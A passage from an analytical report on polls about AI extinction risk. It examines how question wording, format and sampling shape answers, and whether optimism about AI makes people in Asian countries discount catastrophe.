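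Most of the optimists voiced a concern, however. Claude rated 67% of the interviews as positive about AI overall, and only about 11% of people voiced no concern. Even if all of those people were in the positive group, more than four in five of that group voiced a concern.

Anthropic names two weaknesses of its study. The participants were active Claude users who had already found AI worth using, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before asking about developments that would run counter to them, which encourages people to name the downside of whatever they have just praised. Anthropic replies that this order would have strengthened the link in all five pairs about equally, whereas the strength varied a good deal. This suggests that the order isn't the whole explanation, but it could still have strengthened every link somewhat.

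The bigger obstacle is that none of the five pairs involves extinction. Hybrid Horizons' newsletter *What do you want from AI?*, citing the study's appendix, reports that benefit and harm are strongly linked when people speak from direct experience. Someone who relies on a chatbot at night can notice that she is becoming dependent on it. Nobody can learn about extinction from experience, so a link based on daily use may not extend to it.

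About 6.7% of people interviewed raised existential risk, a category that included both extinction and AI becoming uncontrollable. People in South and Southeast Asia were less likely to raise it and tended to worry about unreliable answers and jobs instead. In South Asia, 17% of people had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America.

This gives the regional claim some support, but the pattern isn't limited to Asia. Interviewees in Africa and in South and Central America also raised existential risk less, which suggests that income or the way people use AI may matter more than anything specifically Asian. East Asia also wasn't unusually optimistic in these interviews, since 34.5% of people there did not come out as positive about AI, the same share as in North America.

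The interviewer asked people whether AI could develop in ways contrary to what they valued, but never asked about extinction. A shopkeeper in Jakarta who answers that AI gives her wrong prices is naming the first problem that comes to mind, and she would give the same answer whether she put the chance of extinction at zero or at one in ten.

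## Judging what an answer about extinction measures

Pollsters who ask directly about extinction ask whether people agree with the extinction statement, how likely they think extinction is, how worried they are about it, or which threats they would name or rank highest. The same public can look alarmed on one of these questions and indifferent on another. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years, and about 9% mentioned AI. A year earlier, according to Dupont (2023), the research firm Public First had found that 48% of British adults agreed with the extinction statement and 12% disagreed.

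American answers vary even more. The research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 adults in April 2023 and a similar number that June. The polling company YouGov also asked 20,810 people that April how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. The table shows their results and the sense of discounting that each question comes closest to measuring.

| Question to Americans, 2023 | Answer | Nearest sense of discounting |
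|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with the extinction statement? (June) | 59% agree, 26% disagree | Ranking the risk below other matters |
| What is the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100? (June) | Half give about 15% or more | Thinking it unlikely |
| How likely is extinction from AI in the next 50 years? (April) | 22% at least moderately likely | Thinking it unlikely |
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? (YouGov, April) | 46% very or somewhat concerned | Not worrying, perhaps |
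| How much do you worry in daily life about AI's negative effects? (June) | 32% more than a little | Not worrying |
| Which threat is most likely to cause extinction? (April) | 4% choose AI | Thinking it less likely than other threats |

The share of Americans who seem to take the risk seriously ranges from 4% to 59%, depending on the question. The 4% comes from a question about the most likely cause of extinction, so it doesn't measure how much priority people give to AI risk. Someone who answers nuclear war may still want governments to do more about AI.

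In the April survey, 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31% expected more harm than good. Two months later, 59% agreed with the statement about extinction, more than one would expect if optimism meant discounting the risk. The share of optimists also depends on how the question is asked. Monmouth University had found only 9% that January, in a poll that described AI as computers that can think for themselves and offered fewer answer options.

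### What someone accepts by agreeing with the statement

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the extinction statement in May 2023. The statement is one sentence long and gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. In its report on the June survey, Rethink Priorities listed well-known people's estimates of the risk, which ranged from 2% to more than 90%, and people at either end of that range could sign the statement.

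Members of the public can also want protection against something they think is unlikely. Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages, reported in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) that people supported all six AI policies it asked them about, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

Agreeing is also easy, because respondents don't have to give anything up or choose between issues. In Public First's polling, 4% of people included regulating new technologies such as AI among the three issues on which they wanted politicians to do more, while half chose hospital waiting lists. Dupont thinks this test is too demanding, since people can care about an issue that isn't the first to come to mind, and tackling racism did about as badly. That's a fair reason not to read the 4% as indifference, but it doesn't show that the 48% who agreed see the issue as urgent. Another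 40% neither agreed nor disagreed or gave no opinion, and some of those who did agree had presumably never thought about it before.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may push agreement up, since few people want to seem careless about dangers of that size, but it also puts some people off. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* asked a new American sample to explain their answers, and 31.2% disagreed with the statement. Their most common reasons were objections to the comparison and the benefits of AI, and some people gave more than one reason. The benefits matter most for this report's question.

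| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Share of the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 3% |

Many who put other priorities first objected that AI was far less serious than nuclear war, so they might have accepted a statement without that comparison. Only about 7% of the whole sample disagreed because they thought AI wouldn't cause extinction, so disagreement is almost as poor a measure of belief about the risk of extinction as agreement is.

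If optimism about AI led people to dismiss the risk, we would expect them to mention its benefits when explaining why they disagreed. About 3% of the sample did, and one of them also said that AI had damaging power and needed controlling, like nuclear weapons. People don't always know why they hold a view, so a general liking for AI could still have influenced some of the others.

### Why AI comes low on lists of threats

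In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 Americans chose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list of eleven. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%). AI and robots, listed as a single option, got 16%.

Suppose a woman puts the chance of extinction at 20% from nuclear war, 15% from climate change, 12% from a pandemic and 10% from AI. If asked to choose the three most likely causes from a list, she would leave out AI, even though a 10% chance of extinction is alarming. Her neighbour, who thinks all of these are nearly impossible but AI slightly less so, would include it. A count of these choices would therefore record him, and not her, as concerned about AI, although she thinks it is much more likely to cause extinction.

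Other threats can crowd out AI in this way for whole groups of people. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats put AI among their three. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, which left Democrats with fewer choices for other threats. When YouGov asked about concern instead, the order reversed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts concern at 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives in 2026. Some of that reversal may be a real change, since only 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023. Elsey and Moss suspected crowding out in Britain too, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK mentioned climate change less than others did and AI more. People in a country especially afraid of nuclear war could likewise rank AI low without thinking it any safer than people elsewhere do.

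A question's format can also change how threats rank. In 2023, YouGov asked Britons to choose up to three threats from a list, and 20% chose asteroids while 17% chose AI. In a Public First survey the same year, respondents scored dangers from 0 to 10 and rated a conflict between humans and highly advanced AI well above an asteroid strike.

Answers also depend on whether the pollster names AI. When Elsey and Moss gave people empty boxes to fill in, 9% named AI, about half of the 17% who chose it from YouGov's list. For climate change the difference was reversed, with 58% naming it unprompted and 38% choosing it from the list. Most people who faced the empty boxes gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two each, so one would expect every threat to get a lower percentage on the list, but AI got a higher one. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may never have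 thought of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible once they see it, or that they may think of it but fear looking silly.

Both are possible, but there is some evidence that the idea comes to mind easily. Public First asked people how safe or dangerous AI at least as intelligent as a human would be, and 70% said dangerous. Asked to explain in their own words, they were far more likely to write about machines outsmarting or overpowering people than about jobs or fairness, and several mentioned the *Terminator* films. On the fear of looking silly, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to guess what share of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who said they thought so themselves. The gap could mean that a few people hid their opinion, or that people overestimate how worried others are.

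AI has continued to rank low. In August 2025, YouGov put its list to people in nine Western countries, including Britain, and between 9% and 16% chose AI, according to its *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*. The British figure was 17% in 2023, so it had not risen.

The best evidence that people can rank AI low as an issue and still think it likely to cause extinction comes from a poll that asked about both. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In it, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought extinction likely and also ranked AI that high.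 The other 4% who ranked AI in their top two didn't think extinction likely, and presumably had jobs or something else in mind. An issue ranking alone would have missed more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely.

"Don't care" in Jain's title is a stronger claim than these figures support. A voter may care a good deal about extinction and still put the cost of living and health care first.

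### What "concerned" can mean

YouGov's question about how concerned people are has produced some of the most quoted figures. In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours took the 46% from 2023 as a sign that warnings about AI might no longer sound like science fiction, though it added that this meant taking the results at face value.

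Rethink Priorities explained that a person who says she is concerned about extinction may mean that she thinks it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that she feels anxious about it. Almost everyone could say yes in the second sense. Mentioning AI may not raise concern much, either. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology", with no mention of AI, would end the human race. The two polls are from different years, but some of the concern about AI is probably a general unease about technology.

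Rethink Priorities tried to avoid the ambiguity by asking how much people worry in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. In April 2023, 72% said a little or not at all. But this question covers every kind of harm, and expecting AI to do more harm than good was more strongly associated with worry than belief in extinction was. So someone who thinks extinction quite likely but can't picture it could report little worry, while someone who fears for her job could report a lot.

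Small changes in a question's verb matter too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. That is 27 points higher than in YouGov's 2023 survey, but YouGov had asked about the possibility that AI *will* cause the end of the human race, and it is easier to be concerned that something *could* be a threat. Concern has probably grown, but when YouGov repeated its survey, conservatives were almost exactly as concerned as in 2023.

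Quinnipiac also asked Americans about AI's benefits, which allows a rough test of the claim about optimists. In the poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and 73% were concerned about human survival. At least 7% (73 + 34 − 100) were therefore both optimistic and concerned, so the share of optimists who were concerned could be anywhere from about a fifth to all of them.

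### How the format changes the probability

Asking for a probability seems the most direct way to find out whether people think extinction is unlikely. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to estimate the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common was about 1%, while 13% of people said there was no chance.

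If five people answer 1%, 1%, 15%, 40% and 73%, the most common answer is 1%, the median is 15% and the mean is 26%. A few very high answers pull up the mean, so it describes hardly anyone. The median is a better summary, but it also doesn't show how widely people disagree. Rethink Priorities recommended publishing the whole distribution.

The result also depends on whether people write a number or choose a phrase. In April, Rethink Priorities offered a scale of phrases, and 66% of people chose "not at all likely". In June, people wrote a number, and half gave about 15% or more. Even if everyone below 15% would have chosen "not at all likely", they would make up only 50% of people, compared with 66% in April. The April questions covered ten and fifty years and the June one ran to 2100, which may explain part of the gap.

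The time limit in the question clearly has some effect on the answers. In April, 9% thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. In a YouGov poll around the same time that set no time limit, 44% called extinction very or somewhat likely. YouGov also offered different answer options, so the lack of a time limit isn't the only reason for its higher figure.

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of some 28 surveys, notes that one survey put the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% and another put it at 15%. It argues that people's true belief must be much lower than 15%, because they see several other risks as bigger. This is plausible. If AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction this century, and nuclear war, climate change and pandemics are each at least as likely to cause it, the total chance is at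 least 60%, and few people live as if they believed that. But some may well believe it, and others may use 15% loosely to mean "small but real", which expresses an attitude more than a forecast.

The same caution applies to the word "likely". Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* covered a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 61% called it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If its headline is right, at least 11% of people thought it likely both that AI would destroy humanity and that it would never surpass human intelligence. Both could happen, since AI could help someone make a biological weapon without being smarter than its makers. Still, many people seem to call a possibility likely if a pollster suggests it.

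Public First got very different answers on a related forecast when it changed the question format. When asked to tick every technology they expected within 30 years, 43% of people ticked a computer program as intelligent as a human. When a separate poll asked directly whether that was likely, 72% said yes. Dupont attributes the gap to people's tendency to tick a few examples from a list and stop.

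The share of people who see a risk of extinction also depends on which of a poll's answers are added together. In mid-September 2026, Public First surveyed 2,064 Americans for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The title of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is based on the sum of all three, 63%. The two stronger answers add up to 37%, which is still higher than Jain's 27% from June. The poll also coincided with prominent warnings from current and former Anthropic staff, so some of the 17% may have been reacting to that week's news.

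### A checklist for reading a poll on extinction

- Does the answer bear on likelihood, worry or priority, and is the writer using it for the same one?
- Did the pollster name AI, or did people have to think of it themselves?
- If people chose from a list, what else was on it, and how many could they choose?
- Is the wording "will end humanity", "could threaten survival" or something milder, and over how many years?
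- If the figure is a probability, is it the mean or the median, and did people write a number or choose a phrase?
- Which answers did the writer add together to get the headline figure?
- When did the survey take place, and what was in the news?
- Did the same people answer a question about AI's benefits, and did the pollster publish the overlap?

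## What Asian publics say when asked about catastrophe

Pollsters have asked Asian publics about AI and catastrophe only a few times. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* compiles 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries. Only 21 are about extinction or a catastrophe of similar size, and the widest group of these covers ten countries. Another 12 are about loss of control and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. By contrast, 161 questions from 37 countries are about how people feel about AI in general.

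Surveys that include Asian countries show no single Asian attitude. In a nine-country survey, South Koreans agreed with the extinction statement more often than people in any other country surveyed. Students at China's two leading universities mostly rejected the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Yet in both groups, more people expected AI to do good than harm.

### South Korea, Singapore and Japan

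The British government commissioned the most informative of these surveys shortly before its AI safety summit in 2023. Between 9 and 13 October that year, the pollster Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults online in each of nine countries, including 1,137 people in Japan, 1,134 in Singapore and 1,142 in South Korea. It weighted the answers to match each country's adult population. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, agreement with the extinction statement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea. Japan, Singapore, Britain, Canada, France, Italy and the United States fell in between.

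Deltapoll also asked whether AI has more benefits or more risks. "More benefits" was the most common answer in South Korea, Singapore and Italy, and "more risks" was the most common in the other six countries, including Japan and Germany. Yet South Koreans were 16 points more likely than Germans to agree with the statement, the opposite of what we would expect if optimism about AI led whole countries to discount extinction. Each sample had more than 1,100 people, so a gap that wide is very unlikely to come from sampling error.

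The South Koreans who saw more benefits than risks might still be different people from those who agreed with the statement. Since 44% didn't agree, the two groups must overlap if more than 44% saw more benefits. If half the sample did, for example, at least 6% held both views. But if people could also call benefits and risks equal or say they didn't know, "more benefits" could have been the most common answer with much less than 44%, and the two groups might not overlap at all.

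The share of people who disagreed with the statement is more useful here, because it was no higher than 13% in any of the nine countries. If 40% of South Koreans saw more benefits than risks, and everyone who disagreed with the statement was one of them, 27 of every 40 optimists still didn't object to making the risk of extinction a global priority. If only 30% were optimists, 17 of every 30 didn't object. Some of these people will have had no opinion, and agreeing commits a respondent to nothing, so these figures don't prove that optimists care a great deal about the risk. But they make it hard to argue that South Korean optimists as a group reject the priority.

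If 40% of Germans agreed and at most 13% disagreed, at least 47% took neither side, compared with at least 31% in South Korea. So the two countries may differ mainly in how many people took a side, and only a little in how many rejected the idea.

Deltapoll also asked about worry over AI-assisted cyberattacks, AI-assisted biological weapons, and humans losing control of AI. In nearly all of the nine countries, more than half of respondents were worried about these dangers. The Centre's summary doesn't name the exceptions, so one can't assume that all three Asian publics were above half. If "nearly all" means eight of nine, at least two were.

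The answers from Japan and Singapore also don't fit the usual inference that optimistic publics discount AI's risks. In Singapore, where optimists were the largest group, 76% wanted independent experts to test powerful AI for safety, tied with Britain for the highest share. In Japan, where pessimists were the largest group, 59% wanted this, the lowest share of the nine countries. Support for a government-backed institute to evaluate powerful AI was also lowest in Japan, at 51%.

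Yamakawa attributed Japan's passivity about existential risk partly to a hopeful view of AI, but the Japanese respondents in this survey were lukewarm about precautions without being hopeful. His other reasons, such as the language barrier and the difficulty of seeing so large a risk as real, fit this result better. A habit among Japanese respondents of avoiding strong answers to any question would also fit better.

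South Korea shows that a country's general mood about AI can be a poor predictor of its answers about extinction. In 2023, 56% of South Koreans agreed with the extinction statement, but in 2025 only 16% told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI. South Koreans also expect more ordinary harms. Around seven in ten or more expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), and about four in ten or more expect it to widen the gap between rich and poor.

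The Elders' *Existential threats*, a summary of polling and desk research from the group of former world leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, reports that 56% of South Koreans "believe AI is a global priority". It gives no source, but the figure looks like Deltapoll's with the mention of extinction left out. Someone who wants AI to be a national priority because it will make the country rich could agree with the Elders' wording.

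### Students and the wider public in China

The evidence that best fits the claim about discounting comes from China. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) put nine questions to 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024, in a survey published by the Jamestown Foundation. They recruited the students through an online forum open only to current students and paid them small sums through WeChat.

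Of these students, 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society and 7% disagreed. Asked whether AI could eventually threaten the human race, 17% agreed, 64% disagreed and 19% were neutral or unsure. This time the overlap supports the claim, because at least 44% of the students (80 + 64 − 100), more than half of the optimists, must have both expected more good than harm and rejected the threat. At most 22% of the optimists can have agreed that AI could threaten humanity.

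Most optimists at these two universities treated the risk as small, but it is unclear whether they did so more than their less optimistic classmates. Depending on how the answers overlap, between 55% and 80% of the optimists rejected the threat, while the share among the other students could be anything from none to all. Corvino and Li attribute the students' low worry about AI in daily life to their optimism, but this is a guess, because they broke the answers down by gender and university, not by optimism.

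Another possible reason is that students don't expect AI to become very capable. When asked whether AI will one day be more intelligent than humans, 50% agreed and 33% disagreed. Even if everyone who disagreed also rejected the threat, about half of those who rejected it either expected AI to be more intelligent than humans or weren't sure.

The question about the threat also blurs the difference between thinking the threat unlikely and not worrying about it. It asked students how worried they were that AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race, but Corvino and Li reported the answers as agreement or disagreement that it could. A student who thought the threat possible but far off might not be worried, and so be counted as rejecting it. The researchers modelled the question on one from YouGov, but YouGov had asked how likely extinction from AI was, and 44% of Americans called it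 likely. Comparing 17% with 44% therefore probably exaggerates how much the students and the Americans differ.

Corvino and Li counted 49% of the Chinese students as unworried about the effects AI could have on their lives and 31% as concerned. Rethink Priorities, whose wording they borrowed, had found that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all. On these figures, the students were more uneasy than Americans about AI's effects on their daily lives, even though they dismissed the distant threat more readily.

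Corvino and Li also asked students for two rankings. Among the most likely causes of human extinction, AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Among the risks of AI, existential risk received the second-highest number of first choices, behind surveillance and loss of privacy (27%) and ahead of misinformation and inequality. These results are compatible because the first ranking compares AI with other dangers, while the second compares extinction with AI's other harms. With at least seven risks sharing the votes, existential risk could have come second with little more than 12% of first choices, so the 17% of students who accepted the threat could have put it second by themselves.

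Many students still wanted precautions. Thirty-five percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems (43% opposed it), twice the share who accepted that AI could threaten humanity. At least half of the pause's supporters therefore did not accept the threat, and perhaps wanted a pause because of jobs or surveillance. And 61% disagreed that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, so at least 41% of the students (80 + 61 − 100) were optimists who doubted that AI would be safe without such cooperation.

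This last answer needs some caution because it matches the Chinese government's position. The survey was anonymous, but students had to give a WeChat ID to collect their payment, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of the authorities may have pushed people towards acceptable answers. They thought this risk applied to the questions about regulation and cooperation, but not to the one about threats to humanity. They also warn against extending the results beyond elite students in Beijing, who may know far more about AI than most Chinese people.

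Figures for the wider Chinese public are scarcer and less consistent. The Elders state that 79% of Chinese respondents think AI development should pause, again without a source. Corvino and Li cite a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation, in which 27% of a Chinese sample supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model in 2023. That is close to the students' 35%. The much higher 79% may come from a question about something milder. When the Beijing researchers asked whether an ethics and safety framework should be mandatory for large AI models used in social services, 91% said yes.

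### India, Indonesia and the word "rogue"

In its predictions survey for 2023, Ipsos asked about a kind of catastrophe before most respondents had used a chatbot. It asked 24,471 adults in 34 countries whether a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world that year. The World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023) reports that an average of 27% considered this likely, almost the same as a year earlier. The shares were significantly higher in India, Indonesia and China.

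These three publics were also the most optimistic of the eight in Ipsos's 2026 survey. If more optimistic publics thought such dangers less likely, these three should have been less likely than average to expect the rogue program. The question measures how likely people think the danger is, which is the sense of discounting behind Yamakawa's "underestimation".

However, "problems around the world" could be far less serious than extinction. A faulty trading program that upset stock markets for a day would count. A yes is more striking because the question covers only one year, so people who say yes don't think the event is remote. But they could expect a few rogue programs every year and still think it absurd that AI might end humanity. People in some countries may also be more inclined to call any suggested event likely, and we can't rule that out from the average for AI alone.

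A survey by the research company Forrester found a similar result in India's big cities. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* reports that 45% of respondents in metropolitan India saw AI as a serious threat to society, compared with 36% in Australia and 28% in Singapore. The survey covered more than 4,500 people, about 1,500 of them Indian. The Indians were also the most trusting of AI. Their confidence was highest in AI translation, which 64% trusted, compared with 38% of Singaporeans and 27% of Australians. At least 9% of the Indians (64 + 45 − 100) must have trusted AI translation while regarding AI as a serious threat.

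Some of this is fear of crime. Online scams that use AI were the most common worry in both India (73%) and Singapore (74%). But those figures are almost identical, so scams can't easily explain why Indians were 17 points more likely than Singaporeans to see a threat to society. Vasupradha Srinivasan, an analyst at Forrester, attributed the Indian concern to a partial understanding of how AI works. Yet the same survey found that people who knew more about AI were more worried about bias in it, which suggests that teaching people about AI wouldn't simply reassure them.

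In August 2024, a poll commissioned by The Elders named AI as a threat alongside climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons. It surveyed 2,106 Indians and 2,041 Indonesians, along with people in Brazil, South Africa and the United States. Across the five countries, 60% saw AI as a significant threat, compared with 71% for pandemics and 76% for climate change. The Elders published no separate AI figures for India or Indonesia. The combined figure is weak evidence about either, because the other three countries supplied about 60% of the sample and could in theory account for everyone who saw AI as a significant threat.

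That is extremely unlikely, but it shows why one shouldn't quote the 60% as an Asian result. The poll also gives some indication of what people meant by a threat. Of all respondents, 81% were worried about job losses through automation, so at least 21% had that worry but evidently didn't think it was enough to call AI a significant threat.

Indians appear much calmer about AI in national surveys than in the city survey. Hindustan Times' *Is AI a 'first world problem' right now?*, an analysis of Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries, finds Indians less apprehensive about AI than people in middle-income countries as a whole. It also finds that India ranked 34th in the share of people who had heard or read a lot about AI. In Forrester's sample, 95% of urban Indians said they knew about AI, and Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than 90% of Indians had heard of it.

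The most likely explanation is that the surveys reached different people, as with the gap between Pew's and Ipsos's results in India. City dwellers with an internet connection know about AI, like using it and often see it as dangerous. Many others have no view. Someone who has never heard of AI isn't optimistic about it and hasn't judged its risks to be small. She doesn't worry about extinction from AI, so she meets one of the three definitions of discounting the risk, but she doesn't think it's unlikely, and she might well be alarmed if somebody explained the argument to her.

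Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) reports that in a spring 2026 survey, a median of 28% of people in 18 middle-income countries had heard nothing at all about AI, compared with 9% in 18 high-income countries. People in the middle-income countries were also less likely to expect AI to reduce jobs (36% against 55%) but more likely to say they weren't sure (34% against 22%). The Asian countries in the high-income group are Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and those in the middle-income group are India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, the Philippines, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Sri Lanka.

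The *Hindustan Times* suggested that low concern might come from knowing little about AI. It noted that as Americans became more aware of AI between 2022 and 2026, the share who were mainly concerned rose from 38% to 52%, while the share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 9%. That is only one country, and much else happened in AI during those years. If Indians follow the same path, though, their current low concern is a poor guide to what they will think about catastrophe in a few years.

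Attitudes to AI also differ within Asia. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed a 2024 International Social Survey Programme survey of 29 countries, which asked about losing jobs to AI, riding in a driverless car and having a robot perform an operation. The Philippines showed the highest concern of the 29 countries on all three, while Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than most with the cars and the surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, and the rest was between people in the same country.

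The three questions are not about catastrophe, and Japan shows the danger of using them as a substitute for questions that are. People in Japan are comfortable with robotic surgery, but in Deltapoll's survey they were more likely to see risks than benefits in AI.

### Where catastrophe ranks among AI's other harms

*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, a set of slides by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, presents early results from a survey that asked ordinary people in several Asian countries to weigh an AI catastrophe against other harms AI might do. None of the surveys discussed so far did this. Between June and August 2024, they surveyed 45,135 adults online in China, India, Japan, Germany, Britain and the United States, with quotas to match each country's population. Participants rated their concern about each of seven AI risks on a four-point scale, then picked their top three. The risks were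 existential risk (which the slides describe as "catastrophic outcomes"), autonomous weapons, job losses, misinformation, privacy violations, biased algorithms and economic inequality.

The four-point rating measures how much each risk worries people, and someone can give all seven the highest mark. Picking a top three shows which risks they prioritize, because they have to leave some out. Across all six countries, people most often chose autonomous weapons or job losses as their top concern, with existential risk further down.

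The slides rank six countries by the share of people who put existential risk first, in the order Japan, India, Germany, China, the United States and Britain, but give no percentages. They list the seven risks from least to most often chosen, and if they list the countries the same way, Japan chose existential risk least often and Britain most often. In either direction, the order doesn't separate Asia from the West, because Germany falls between India and China. It doesn't follow optimism either, because Japan and India are next to each other, although India is one of the most optimistic publics in Asia and Japan is the least optimistic of the eight that Ipsos surveyed.

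The ranking for autonomous weapons probably explains part of Japan's position. The order on that question is China, India, the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany, so Japan is near the opposite end from its place on existential risk. Each person has only one top concern, so many Japanese who might otherwise have chosen catastrophe may have chosen weapons that kill civilians. Some of them could have had the same fear in mind, since people often picture out-of-control AI as machines that decide for themselves whom to kill. The ratings from the first step would settle this, because people could rate both weapons and existential risk highly there.

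People's greatest worries may also differ from their priorities for government action. Gallego and colleagues showed participants pairs of hypothetical international AI agreements with randomly varied features and asked which they preferred. Participants most favored agreements on protecting personal data, even though weapons and jobs were more common top concerns. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that people may think regulation works better for privacy. If so, someone could consider an AI catastrophe the gravest danger and still prefer a treaty on data because they doubt that any treaty would prevent the catastrophe.

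A more recent Public First poll surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, Singapore, India, Indonesia and Vietnam. When GZERO Media (2026) reported the results in June, slightly more than one in three people had named the development of AI as one of their main worries for the coming five years, which put it above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. AI usually ranks much lower on lists of political issues in Britain and the United States. Common fears included job losses, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over advanced AI, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

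The five Asian countries make up only a third of the list, so we can't assume those fears came from them. People in the United States and Canada were the most negative about AI's effect on society, followed by people in France, Britain and Germany. People in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive. The scenarios in which AI takes control could have come mainly from the pessimistic countries. When Anthropic's interviewer asked Claude users about their worries without naming extinction, users in South and Southeast Asia were less likely than others to raise existential risk.

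### What pollsters have asked in each country

The table matches the answers to the three senses of discounting. It leaves out questions about AI in general, such as Public First's, but includes Forrester's about a serious threat to society. That is the closest any of these surveys came to asking people in Singapore what they believe about catastrophe, rather than how much they worry about it or what priority they give it. An empty cell means that the published summaries of these surveys give no answer for that country, though the question may have been asked there. Ipsos, for instance, asked about a rogue AI program in 34 countries, including Japan and South Korea, but the World Economic Forum singles out only India, Indonesia and China. National pollsters working in Japanese, Korean or Chinese may also have asked about catastrophe.

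| Public | Do people think it likely? | Are people worried about it? | Do people give it priority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | | Asked in 2023 about losing control of AI; more than half worried in nearly all nine countries | 56% agree with the extinction statement (2023) |
| Japan | | Asked in 2023, as in South Korea; rated existential risk in 2024, no percentage | Between 40% and 56% agree with the extinction statement (2023) |
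| Singapore | 28% see AI as a serious threat to society | Asked in 2023, as in South Korea | Between 40% and 56% agree with the extinction statement (2023) |
| China | Above the 27% average for a rogue AI program (2023); 17% of elite students say AI could threaten humanity (2024) | Rated existential risk in 2024, no percentage | Elite students put existential risk second among AI's risks, by first choices (2024) |
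| India | Above the 27% average for a rogue AI program (2023); 45% in big cities see AI as a serious threat to society | Rated existential risk in 2024, no percentage | Ranked existential risk in 2024, next to Japan in the order of countries |
| Indonesia | Above the 27% average for a rogue AI program (2023) | | |
| Malaysia | | | |
| Thailand | | | |

Worry is the column with the fewest usable numbers, in keeping with the shortage of questions about feeling that Dreksler and colleagues found.

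All the figures in the table also predate autumn 2026. Pew finished its 2026 interviews outside the United States in May, and GZERO Media reported Public First's results in June. By autumn, as the *Hindustan Times* put it, the public debate had moved from whether AI will take people's jobs to whether it will kill everyone, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for AI development to be calibrated in case the technology goes rogue.

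## Comparing one country with another

Poll results can mislead when we compare countries to see whether publics more optimistic about AI worry less about extinction. A pattern across countries may be absent, or even reversed, among people within each country. A gap between two countries may also come from how people answer questionnaires, whom the pollster reached or how a translator worded the question.

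### Patterns across countries and patterns among people

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) gave the classic warning against using group averages to draw conclusions about individuals. In the 1930 American census, which covered 97 million people aged ten or over, about 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States. Yet states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. The usual explanation is that immigrants mostly settled where the existing residents could read.

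| Robinson's correlations, 1930 | Among individuals | Across 48 states | Across nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | +0.12 | −0.53 | −0.62 |
| Being Black and being illiterate | +0.20 | +0.77 | +0.95 |

Someone with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants read better than natives. In the second row, the state figures point in the right direction but make the link look about four times as strong as it was. The correlations also grew when Robinson merged the states into larger regions, which is a bad sign for comparisons between whole countries.

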